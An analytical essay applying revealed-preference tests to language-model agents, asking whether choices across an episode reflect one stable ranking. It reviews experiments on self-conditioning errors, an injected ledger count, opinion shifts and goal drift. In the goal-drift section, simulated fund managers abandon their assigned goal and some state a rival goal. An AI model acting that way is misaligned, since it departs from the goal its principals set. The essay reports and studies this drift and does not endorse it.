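# Is a language-model agent's episode the work of one chooser or of a sequence of selves?

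## Agent episodes and the consistency tests applied to them

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a large language model many times. The model receives an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web search or a booking system, and writes a request to use one of them. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes again. This repeats until the model finishes the task or something stops it. Along the way the agent makes choices, such as which supplier to recommend or which repair to try first.

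Economists use revealed-preference tests to check whether a set of choices could have come from a single stable ranking of the options, and researchers have begun to run these tests on language models. Here, the *chooser* is whatever has that ranking. When a shopper fills a basket, the chooser is rarely in doubt. An agent is a harder case because it reads its own earlier text before each new choice. That text can shift the choice, so the log of one run may contain choices that no single ranking explains. The agent may be inconsistent, or the tester may have pooled choices made by different choosers or misdescribed the options. The test alone cannot show which explanation is right.

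### How an episode runs

An *episode* is one run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action, and a *step* is one call to the model within it, ending in an action or a message. Training has already fixed the model's weights, the numbers that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next, and an ordinary episode leaves them alone. What grows is the *context*: all the text the model receives at a step, its own earlier output included. If $h_t$ is the context at step $t$, $\theta$ the weights, $y_t$ the output and $r_t$ the tool's result, an episode comes down to

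$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + y_t + r_t.$$

The tilde means the software draws the output at random from the probabilities the model computes, and the plus sign joins one text to the end of another.

Google's *Thought signatures*, a page for developers who build on the company's Gemini models, gives a small worked example. A user asks an agent to check flight AA100 and, if it is late, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. The first request to the model contains only the user's message, and the model replies with a call to a flight-status tool. The second request contains the message, the call and the result (delayed, now leaving at noon), and the model replies with a call to book a taxi for 10 a.m. The third contains all of this plus the booking confirmation. The model keeps no memory between the three requests, so the software sends the whole history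 each time. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, describes the same loop as a function with a hidden argument. The user sees a message go in and a message come out, but the function also takes the history as input and returns a longer one.

If an agent picks A at one step and B at a later one, with the same weights, the difference has to come from the context or from random sampling. Sampling complicates consistency tests because the same context can produce A on one run and B on the next. It is also getting harder to turn off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the reasoning features of its Claude models, the newer models reject any request that changes the sampling settings from their defaults. To find out whether a reversal was due to chance, a tester therefore has to rerun the step several times from the same context and count how often each choice occurs.

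The software can switch to a model with different weights mid-episode, for instance after a safety filter has blocked the first one. The decision-maker has then literally changed, so it would be unsurprising if the choices changed too. The question is harder in the ordinary case, where a single model runs throughout.

### What passes from one step to the next

Most of what passes from one model call to the next is visible text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory", which holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) on current models. Each output becomes part of the next input, and OpenAI's *conversation state* guide likewise instructs developers to append the previous output to the next request. An agent's *self-generated context* is the part of the context that it wrote itself or caused by its own actions.

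Changes in the outside world also carry over to later steps, whether or not the later context mentions them. The taxi stays booked, and a file the agent deleted stays deleted, though at a later step the agent may be able to discover the deletion only by checking.

The third thing is hidden reasoning, which many current models write before they answer. Anthropic never shows developers the raw text, but gives them either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that they send back with the next request. A later step can therefore draw on reasoning that someone reading the log cannot see. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn of a conversation, while earlier Opus models keep it only for the current turn. But Anthropic counts a whole loop of tool calls as one turn, so an agent working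 from a single instruction keeps its reasoning on either kind of model. The earlier models drop it only when the user writes again. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, and the GPT-5.6 models carry it over. Reasoning does not pass between OpenAI's model families.

Some recent Claude models write short progress notes between tool calls. The next step receives each note in full, but the developer receives a summary, normally a sentence or two, so a log can be incomplete evidence of what the next step read. A tester who reads "the team seems to value support quality" in a log may be reading a summary of a longer and more persuasive note.

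An agent can also lose information between steps. When a context grows too long, the software can replace its older part with a summary, a procedure called compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary and the developer can keep the most recent turns word for word. OpenAI replaces the older material with an encrypted item that carries forward state and reasoning but is, in the company's words, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option to clear old tool results by rule, which can leave a conclusion in the context after the evidence for it has gone. Evaluators use these methods too. The testing framework of UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has its own forms of compaction and can warn the model to save what it needs to a memory file first.

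Waites set the threshold for compaction to zero, so that a single message triggered it, and then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent said it had not. It accurately described the summary in its context, but explained it as a briefing that "the system" had supplied at the start. Once Waites added a line with the number of compactions so far, the agent answered correctly. One anecdote about one agent is weak evidence, but it seems right that a step can draw only on its context, and that a context doesn't reliably show where each passage in it came from.

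A recent change limits experiments on agent episodes. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on several of its newest models, the company accepts hidden reasoning only together with the unaltered history that produced it. The aim is to stop rivals from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. If a developer edits an earlier message, the request fails unless the developer has opted to have the affected reasoning dropped. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. An experimenter under this rule cannot delete a note from the middle of an episode and rerun the rest with the later hidden reasoning held fixed.

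### Menus, choice functions and the axioms

Let $X$ be a finite set of options. A *menu* is the set of options available at one choice, and it can be any non-empty subset $S$ of $X$. A *choice function* $c$ selects one member, $c(S)$, from each menu. A strict preference ordering ranks everything in $X$ from best to worst without ties. It rationalizes the choices if $c(S)$ is the top-ranked member of $S$ for every menu in the data. Choices are *rationalizable* if at least one strict ordering rationalizes them. The tester can't observe the ordering and has to infer it from the choices.

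The simplest check is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). It requires that a chooser who picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. Someone who picks A from the menu {A, B} and then B from {A, B, C} violates it. Adding C may make C the best choice, but it gives no reason to switch from A to B.

WARP compares choices two at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies that involve three or more choices. Suppose a chooser meets only pairs, and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No two of these choices contradict each other, so WARP holds, but no ordering can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. An option $x$ is directly revealed preferred to $y$ if the chooser picked $x$ from a menu that also held $y$. The *strong axiom*, SARP, forbids cycles of any length in this relation. For a finite set of options, a strict ordering can rationalize the choices if and only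 if they satisfy SARP. If an ordering produced the choices, a cycle would place some option above itself, which is impossible. If there is no cycle, some option has nothing revealed preferred to it, so we can rank that option first, remove it, and repeat with the rest until the ranking is complete.

Both axioms assume that a pick reveals a strict preference. Without that assumption they cannot rule out any log, because a chooser who is indifferent among all the options could produce any of them. Economists who study spending avoid this problem by using prices, in the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) presents GARP as a test for language models. At each observation $t$ the model faces prices $p_t$ and buys a bundle of goods $x_t$. If another bundle $x_s$ would have cost no more at those prices, so that $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$,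 then $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$, and chains extend the relation as before. GARP requires that whenever $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, directly or through a chain, $x_t$ was not strictly cheaper than $x_s$ when the model bought $x_s$. The axiom allows ties, and a choice violates it only by passing up a bundle revealed to be at least as good that cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the amount of each good could explain them all.

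In a simple example, an agent buys computing and storage on two days. On Monday computing costs 1 a unit and storage costs 2, and the agent spends 10 on 2 units of computing and 4 of storage. On Tuesday the prices swap, and it spends 10 on 4 units of computing and 2 of storage. Tuesday's bundle would have cost 8 on Monday, so Monday's bundle is revealed preferred to it. Monday's bundle would also have cost 8 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's bundle is revealed preferred to Monday's, and the two choices together violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

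The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how badly the agent's choices fail GARP. The tester shrinks every budget by a common factor $e$ when deciding what the agent could have afforded, and the index is the largest $e$ at which the contradiction disappears. In this example the index is 0.8, because with a budget below 8 the agent could not have afforded either bundle when it bought the other. Data that satisfy GARP score 1. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in four domains, higher than people score in comparable experiments, though the GPT-3.5 tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

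A known defect of the CCEI is that it can equal 1 even though GARP fails, when one of the comparisons holds with exact equality. Measures based on how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistency avoid this defect, but they can jump when a bundle changes slightly. Andrews prefers to keep the CCEI and draw the prices at random, and he proves that the defect then has probability zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that each choice depends only on the prices and income of its own observation. That is reasonable for separate queries, each with a fresh context, but not within an episode, where the record of Monday's purchase is in the context on Tuesday. The proof therefore doesn't apply within an episode, though its conclusion might still hold.

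His tests also presuppose a chooser, because they check whether answers "attributed to a single agent" are consistent. He suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role.

### What an agent's earlier output can do

An agent's earlier output can affect a later choice in several ways, most of them uncontroversial. One is by changing the world. If the agent has paid one hosting provider a setup fee, choosing that provider afterwards means keeping a service it has already paid to set up. A tester who treats the choices before and after the payment as choices from the same set of options has recorded the options incorrectly.

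The output may also have added information. For example, the agent might decide to run a speed test, find that provider B is faster, and switch to B. This changes its ranking of providers without changing what it wants from a provider. Calculations can also add information. If the agent adds up three years of fees from prices already in its context, the total is new to the later steps, and any of them could check the sum.

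The remaining case is the *bare record*, which is self-generated text that shows an earlier choice or opinion but adds no fact about the world. Examples are "I chose A" and, when nothing the agent has read supports it, "support quality seems important". Such text can change later choices, and the serious dispute is over this kind of influence. Standard theory has no agreed place for it, because the menu looks the same as before and the chooser has learned nothing about the menu.

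In practice, information and a bare record can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the agent read an email in which the team asked for good support, wrote its note, and then lost the email to compaction. The note is now the only trace of real evidence. A step that finds such a note in its context can't tell whether it was based on an email, and it may be sensible to treat the note as a colleague's summary. A tester with the complete log can tell, at least where the reasoning is readable. So the agent may see evidence in a text that the tester would class as a bare record.

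### A log of six choices

An agent has to recommend one of three hosting providers, A, B and C, and compares them in pairs. After three comparisons, it writes a note that the team seems to value support quality, though it has read nothing new. Then it goes through the pairs again.

| Choice | Menu | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A |
| 2 | B, C | B |
| 3 | A, C | A |
| | *The agent writes its note* | |
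| 4 | A, B | B |
| 5 | B, C | B |
| 6 | A, C | C |

We can rule out luck and ties if we assume that reruns from the same contexts give the same picks, and that each time the agent would have paid a little extra for the provider it picked.

Choices 1 to 3 fit only the ordering A, B, C, and choices 4 to 6 fit only B, C, A. Each half on its own passes every test above. The whole log fails even WARP, because the agent picks A over B and later B over A, and does the same with A and C. These reversals also mean that, strictly speaking, the six choices don't form a choice function, which allows only one answer per menu. Only A moves between the two orderings, from top to bottom, and the agent prefers B to C throughout.

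The CCEI needs prices and budgets, but there is a cruder score for data like these, which economists call the Houtman–Maks index: the largest share of the choices that any one ordering can explain. Here it is four out of six. Three orderings reach that figure. Two of them are the orderings of the two halves, and the third, B, A, C, fits neither half. The score also ignores the sequence. Shuffle the six choices so that the reversals fall all over the episode and it remains four out of six, although a log with one clean break at the note looks like a very different thing from a log that flickers. (How easily a short log passes such tests by chance is a separate matter.)

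The clean break can be read in three ways. On the first, there was one chooser, and its preferences changed at the note. On the second, one chooser kept the same preferences but the options changed, because recommending A with that note on file is a different option from recommending A without it. On the third, different choosers, each consistent, made the choices before and after the note, and the tester was wrong to put those choices in one batch.

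Existing practice doesn't settle which of these is right. Andrews counts it as a violation when a model answers a reworded problem differently, but he doesn't test across roles, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Both rules make sense for questions that a tester writes, but either could apply to a note that the agent wrote to itself. The note might only reword the same three comparisons, in which case the reversal counts against the agent. Or it might have the same effect as a tester assigning a role, turning a general adviser into one who speaks for a team that cares about support. In that case, the agent's choices in the two halves of the log need not agree.

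## How an agent's own output changes what it does next

Before we blame an inconsistency on an agent's own text, we need to know how consistent the model is without that text. The natural baseline is to ask each question in a fresh context, where the model cannot see its earlier answers. If the model still reversed itself about A when asked the six hosting questions this way, we would not need the note about support quality to explain the reversal.

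### Consistency with a fresh context

The near-perfect scores that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 are an early baseline of this kind, and they suggest that even an old model can spend money consistently when the problem is small. Andrews cites two later papers that found less consistent choices. Wen (2025) found that giving a model a professional persona, such as "economist", made its purchases considerably less consistent, although the persona gave it no information about the goods. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and found widespread violations, but fewer when the models reasoned for longer.

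Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Each question went into a separate session, and the model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster count a model as preferring A if A is the more probable answer, so the result doesn't depend on a single random draw. A model computes a score for each token it might write next. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scores for the two letters, the odds of A against B at the standard sampling setting are $e^{u_A - u_B}$. They read these scores directly for the seven models with public weights. For the other five, they estimated the odds, mostly by asking the same question many times.

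To test for cycles, the study had each model choose between each pair in a set of three portfolios. When two of the answers formed a chain (A over B and B over C), the model passed if it also preferred A to C. Flipping coins would pass half the time. Four of the twelve models passed every time, and seven more passed at least 95.7% of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst, at 85.7%, though the paper's discussion gives 95.7% as the minimum. No model ever preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk. All were averse to risk, but the degree varied almost fourfold, so if the software switched models midway through an episode, a choice could be reversed even if the context had no influence.

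The same models did much worse when only an option's letter changed. Buchanan and Foster showed them one portfolio twice, once as option A and once as option B. An unbiased model would give each letter half the probability, but nine of the twelve gave one letter more than 95% on average. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, and Buchanan and Foster argue that it decides the outcome only when the options are identical or nearly so. They still had to correct for it, so they asked each question again with the letters swapped and combined the two sets of scores to cancel the effect of position. The high transitivity scores therefore describe an average over two presentations, whereas a log of an episode contains only one.

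They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and in risk. This should not affect the odds between the original two. If $D$ is the change in the logarithm of those odds, their index is

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

which equals 1 when nothing changes. Average scores ran from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. An index of 0.920 corresponds to odds that shift by a factor of about 1.2, and an index of 0.122 to a factor of about 15. But a shift in the odds violates WARP only if it makes the less probable option the more probable one. A model that picks A over B with odds of 100 to 1 can lose most of that margin and still pick A, so a model can do badly on this index and have a clean record of actual picks.

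A model can rank options consistently and still value them inconsistently in dollars. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a short description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For some questions, the models had to give the most this person would pay for an item. For others, they saw two offers and had to say how much the price of the second would have to change before the person was indifferent between them. If all the answers come from one set of dollar values, the two kinds of answer must agree. For example, if the person would pay up to \$400 for a flight that costs \$300 and up to \$500 for one that costs \$350, the second flight is the better deal by \$50, so its price would have to rise by \$50.

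Ford and colleagues asked 300 such questions 15 times each, in separate calls, so that random variation would average out. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of domain and described person. For five of the models, no set of values fitted the average answers in any of the nine groups. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted in four of the groups. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave detectably different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%. The best possible fit was typically off by only 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels.

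The questions were about what somebody else would pay, so the inconsistency is in the models' estimates and doesn't show that they have several sets of preferences. A person guessing at a stranger's budget might do no better, though Ford and colleagues collected no human answers to compare. Still, some kinds of question produce contradictions from the start, so a tester can't assume that a contradiction within an episode comes from the episode. Simple rankings seem to be the safest questions to use. A reversal like the one in the hosting log would stand out there, unless the model was close to indifferent between the providers.

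### Errors that breed errors

The clearest evidence that a model's earlier output affects its later output comes from an arithmetic task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

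Even if a model gets each turn right with a constant probability $p$, its chance of completing $t$ turns without error is $p^t$. This falls to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ turns, which is 69 turns for $p = 0.99$. But Sinha and colleagues found that $p$ was not constant, because accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. They wanted to know whether the length of the context or the mistakes in it caused the decline.

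Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlling the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history made them worse too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*.

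The scoring rule counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Earlier mistakes also have no bearing on the number the model has to look up, because the dictionary hasn't changed. In that respect the history is only a record, but the model's accuracy still changed. Each sum has a right answer, so a wrong one would not normally be explained by a change in the model's preferences.

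Sinha and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. They compare the effect to a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". The experiment gives no reason to think that a different chooser has taken over, because the same chooser can start making more errors, as a person does when tired.

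Reasoning removed the effect, at least in the Qwen3 family. When these models could think before they answered, their accuracy at turn 100 did not drop even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the context no longer held their earlier reasoning. Many current agents do keep their earlier reasoning, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation shows, so if removing it protected the Qwen3 models, these agents may lack that protection.

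Gemma3 12B also kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and it did better the fewer turns it saw. This works because the task needs nothing from the past except the latest total. An agent choosing a hosting provider may need an email from fifty steps ago, and a short window would remove that email along with the mistakes. Telling the models to recheck earlier answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled up the context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made new mistakes while checking.

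It is harder to say how often this happens to agents on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read another group's notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks, and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They made these judgments after the fact, without a controlled comparison, and an agent may repeat a failed search simply because it has no better idea.

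A similar experiment in Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) shows why it matters whether the old text carries information. Serval had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, keep a ledger for 400 steps. Each line began with a count of the records so far, and the model never got the count wrong in 20 undisturbed runs, or 8,000 steps in all. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count, usually after one step.

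The model failed by Serval's scoring, but each of those lines would count as correct under the rule that Sinha and colleagues use, since the model added one to the previous number. I think the second verdict describes the model's conduct more accurately. The model needs the previous count to produce the next one, and a clerk who opens a ledger at line 111 will normally write 112. The altered line gave the model false information rather than serving only as a record, and the model dropped it as soon as it had a better source. The alteration changed the model's belief about the task, if we want to use that word for a small model that copies and adds.

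Serval also inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, and the count then went wrong in all 20 runs. So text that a model did not write can also make it miscount. An experimenter who claims that an agent's own words caused a change should therefore check that other text of the same length does not have the same effect.

### Drift from an assigned goal

Unlike sums, which have right answers, goals are closer to preferences. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the agent could buy and sell stocks. Some stocks suited the assigned goal and others suited a rival goal,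 such as profit.

Arike and colleagues measure *goal drift* against a run without any competing influence. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that went into suitable stocks in that baseline run, and $\phi_e$ the share in the run under study, then

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that puts 80% of its money into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the other run has a drift of 0.2.

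In one experiment, the agent received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news about successful competitors for 30 quarters, all favouring the rival goal. When the assigned goal was profit, drift at the end ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models. When it was low emissions, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent more strongly that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. However, the pressure came from outside and included information about the fund and what its stakeholders wanted, which a human manager might reasonably give some weight. The experiment is therefore little evidence about the effect of an agent's own output.

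In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then switch to its real goal of low emissions. Even with the stronger instructions, all four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money in the wrong place in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

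By the time the agent had to switch goals, its context was full of its own profitable trades, and more than 95% of its portfolio was in stocks that suited the profit goal. Arike and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the text from that of the portfolio. When they replaced the whole profit phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the messages the agent had received during that phase but replaced everything it had written with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these strings. They conclude that the agents tend to imitate the pattern of their earlier replies, but they call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

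I doubt that this last test shows anything about goals. An agent that imitates random strings can't operate the trading tools, and an agent that buys nothing suitable receives the maximum score for drift, so the score is the same whether the agent has come to favour profit or has stopped working.

The agents' own statements are better evidence. At the end of the runs that combined a profit phase with outside pressure, Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini gave something close to the rival goal in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, though Sonnet did drift when it continued a history that GPT-4o mini had written. An agent that both acts on a new goal and reports it may have changed its preferences, or it may have lost track of the task. To know that the profit phase was over, the agent had to look up the size of the fund and compare it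 with the target. An agent that wrongly believed it was still in that phase would buy the same stocks and might well describe its goal in the same way, even though it still wanted to follow its instructions.

Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their results are best taken as an account of how drift can happen, not as an estimate of how much today's agents drift.

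### Holding on to an earlier investment

People sometimes put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*. A common test compares people who chose the project with people who took it over from someone else. Both groups face the same prospects, so if the first group invests more, the likely cause is that the earlier choice was their own.

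The trading experiment includes a measure close to this. Besides new purchases, Arike and colleagues recorded how much of the old, profit-oriented portfolio the agent still held at the end, despite instructions to sell the stocks with comparatively high emissions. The models were generally worse at selling these stocks than at avoiding new high-emission purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows this most clearly. Without outside pressure, it put almost no new money into high-emission stocks, but it kept more of its old ones the longer the profit phase had lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nearly everything it should have, falling slightly short only in the most difficult conditions.

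Haiku's behaviour looks like a bias towards leaving things alone. It is not escalation in the strict sense, because Haiku put no new money into the old investment. Arike and colleagues also compare it to the way people treat acts and omissions differently. When filler replaced the profit phase, so that the context no longer showed the agent making those trades, drift fell sharply on every measure except Haiku's failure to sell. This supports the inaction reading, because if Haiku had kept the stocks because of its own earlier decisions, removing the record of those decisions should have made a difference.

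GPT-4o mini is a better candidate, since its purchases also continued to depart from the assigned goal. But the old stocks had done what the agent bought them to do, and the only reason to sell them was that the goal had changed. The portfolio was also a real feature of the agent's situation. Selling costs money in an actual market, so an agent may be right to keep what it has.

An experimenter looking for escalation that bears on who chooses would have to keep the holdings and prospects the same and vary only whether the context contains "I bought these" or "the previous manager bought these". If the agent kept the holdings in the first case and sold them in the second, the record of who bought them would alone have caused the difference.

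### Opinions that move as the context grows

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to do, and then asked again. For questions about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, the model either debated another model for ten rounds or heard another model try to persuade it. For political questions, such as whether to support gun control, it read long texts by political authors or did its own research on them. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool or an action implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might, and had another model judge which position the choice implied.

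The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's position changed, first in what it said and then in what it did. The persuasion figures are for the technique of providing relevant facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
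| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Chance can't have changed many of GPT-5's stated political opinions, because only 1.7% of them changed after research. The figures for actions are all about 8% or higher, so chance could have a larger effect there.

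Most of the text that moved these models was not their own. In a debate, the context includes the model's own arguments and ten rounds of an opponent's. A moral argument can be a reason to change one's mind even if it adds no facts about the world, and we don't normally call people inconsistent because an opponent convinced them. Agents have the most influence over their context in the research condition, where they select the sources and write the notes, but their stated opinions moved least there. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents keep only short excerpts and summaries, which leaves less text to influence them. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agent's own notes have little influence.

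Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to information. For each of ten political topics, they used a measure of similarity in meaning to find the most relevant sentences in the reading material, then blanked them out. This made no consistent difference. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 86.7% of cases with the ten most relevant sentences missing, and in 90% with 200 missing. The results were also inconsistent when the models read only the relevant sentences. Geng and colleagues infer that the shift comes more from a text's general framing than from particular facts. That may be right, but the test removes only the most obvious information and probably leaves some of the rest. A book that argues for small government for 80,000 words still gives a reader grounds for a view on gun control after the sentences about guns are removed.

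The changes in these experiments are hard to classify. Geng and colleagues call them changes in belief, but support for gun control depends on one's values as well as one's beliefs about what guns do. Under persuasion, most of the changes in GPT-5's and Claude 4 Sonnet's stated opinions happened within the first few rounds, while their actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. A tester who checked the stated opinions for consistency could therefore place the break at a different point in the episode from one who checked the actions.

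### Which results bear on who chooses

A shift in an agent's behavior raises the question of who is choosing only if new options or new information can't explain it. It must also be a shift in preference, because a mistake in a sum or a wrong belief about the task can be explained without a new chooser. None of the experiments on accumulated context meets all these conditions. Self-conditioning comes from text that gives the model no reason to change, but it affects only accuracy. In the trading task, something like a goal may have changed, but the portfolio had changed too. The opinions that Geng and colleagues measured are partly preferences, but the models had read arguments or books.

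In the portfolio choices made in fresh contexts, the irrelevant order of the options affected what looks like a preference. The experimenter set that order, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of a model's own output. It seems likely that a bare record could also shift an agent's preferences, but that is an inference from several partial results.

Self-conditioning still matters for consistency tests, because imitation can make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that has written "I choose A" three times may write it a fourth time because it is copying itself, just as a model with a history of wrong sums produces another. Passing WARP this way would be little evidence about the agent's preferences. So testers need the fresh-context baseline for logs that pass as well as for logs that fail.

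When the agent in the hosting log wrote its note, its context already showed it choosing A over B and A over C. If it had imitated those choices, it would have chosen A both times again. Instead it reversed both, so the note must have outweighed the record of its earlier choices, and a tendency to repeat itself can't explain why.

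## The first reading: the agent's preferences changed

On the first reading, one agent made all six choices in the hosting log, and its ranking of the providers changed when it wrote the note. A single ordering can't describe such an agent, but a family of orderings can. Write $\succ_h$ for the agent's ranking after history $h$, where the history is everything in the context so far. The choice from a menu $S$ is then

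$$c(S \mid h) = \text{the option in } S \text{ that } \succ_h \text{ ranks highest}.$$

The chooser is now the rule that assigns a ranking to each history, and its preferences change whenever the rule assigns different rankings to an earlier history and a later one. (Someone could also keep one ranking and write the history into the description of each option, which is the second reading.)

If the rule that assigns a preference ranking to each history is unrestricted, this definition fits every log. The context changes at every step, so each history occurs only once, and the tester can always find a ranking that puts the agent's actual choice first. The first reading is informative about the agent only if someone specifies which features of the history can affect the ranking.

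### Habits and how to test for them

Economists usually let preferences depend on the previous purchase. In a *habit model*, utility has the form $u(x_t, x_{t-1})$, so the value of today's coffee depends on how much coffee the person drank yesterday. If the chooser doesn't look ahead, the model is easy to test. The tester groups the choices by the preceding pick and checks each group for cycles, because the model allows only one ranking per group.

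The hosting log fails this test. Choices 3 and 6 offer the same menu, A and C, and both come right after a pick of B, but the agent picks A at choice 3 and C at choice 6. No ranking that depends only on the previous pick can produce both picks.

A chooser that plans ahead could still produce the log if it gets the most out of B right after A. At choice 3 it might take A, although it would otherwise prefer C, because it knows that a choice between A and B comes next. It takes C at choice 6 because no choice follows. A tester can check this explanation by changing the next menu and seeing whether choice 3 changes. Turansick (2024), in *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, proves that when current choices do not respond to the next menu, the behaviour of planners is indistinguishable from that of choosers who never look ahead. In that case the tester can treat the agent as one that never looks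 ahead.

Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, tests a habit model on shoppers who do look ahead and who face changing prices. Auer lets habits attach to attributes such as sugar instead of whole products, but the idea is easier to see with products. If we leave discounting aside and assume that leftover money has a constant value, a shopper buys each good until

$$p_t = u_1(x_t, x_{t-1}) + u_2(x_{t+1}, x_t),$$

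where $u_1$ is the value of a little more of the good today and $u_2$ is the effect of today's purchase on tomorrow's utility. The tester sees the price but not how it divides between the two terms. The test is whether any division makes all the terms fit a single concave function $u$.

A habit can explain choices that fail the ordinary tests. In the earlier example, an agent bought 2 units of computing and 4 of storage on Monday, then 4 of computing and 2 of storage on Tuesday, which violated GARP. On Monday, computing cost 1 per unit, and the last unit might have been worth 3 that day but reduced Tuesday's value by 2. Storage cost 2 per unit, and the last unit might have been worth 0.5 on Monday and another 1.5 on Tuesday. In both cases, the total value over the two days equals the price. Tuesday is the last day, so the last units bought then had no later effects and were worth just their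 prices, 2 for computing and 1 for storage. The same-day value of an extra unit therefore falls as the quantity rises, from 3 to 2 for computing and from 1 to 0.5 for storage, as consumer theory normally assumes.

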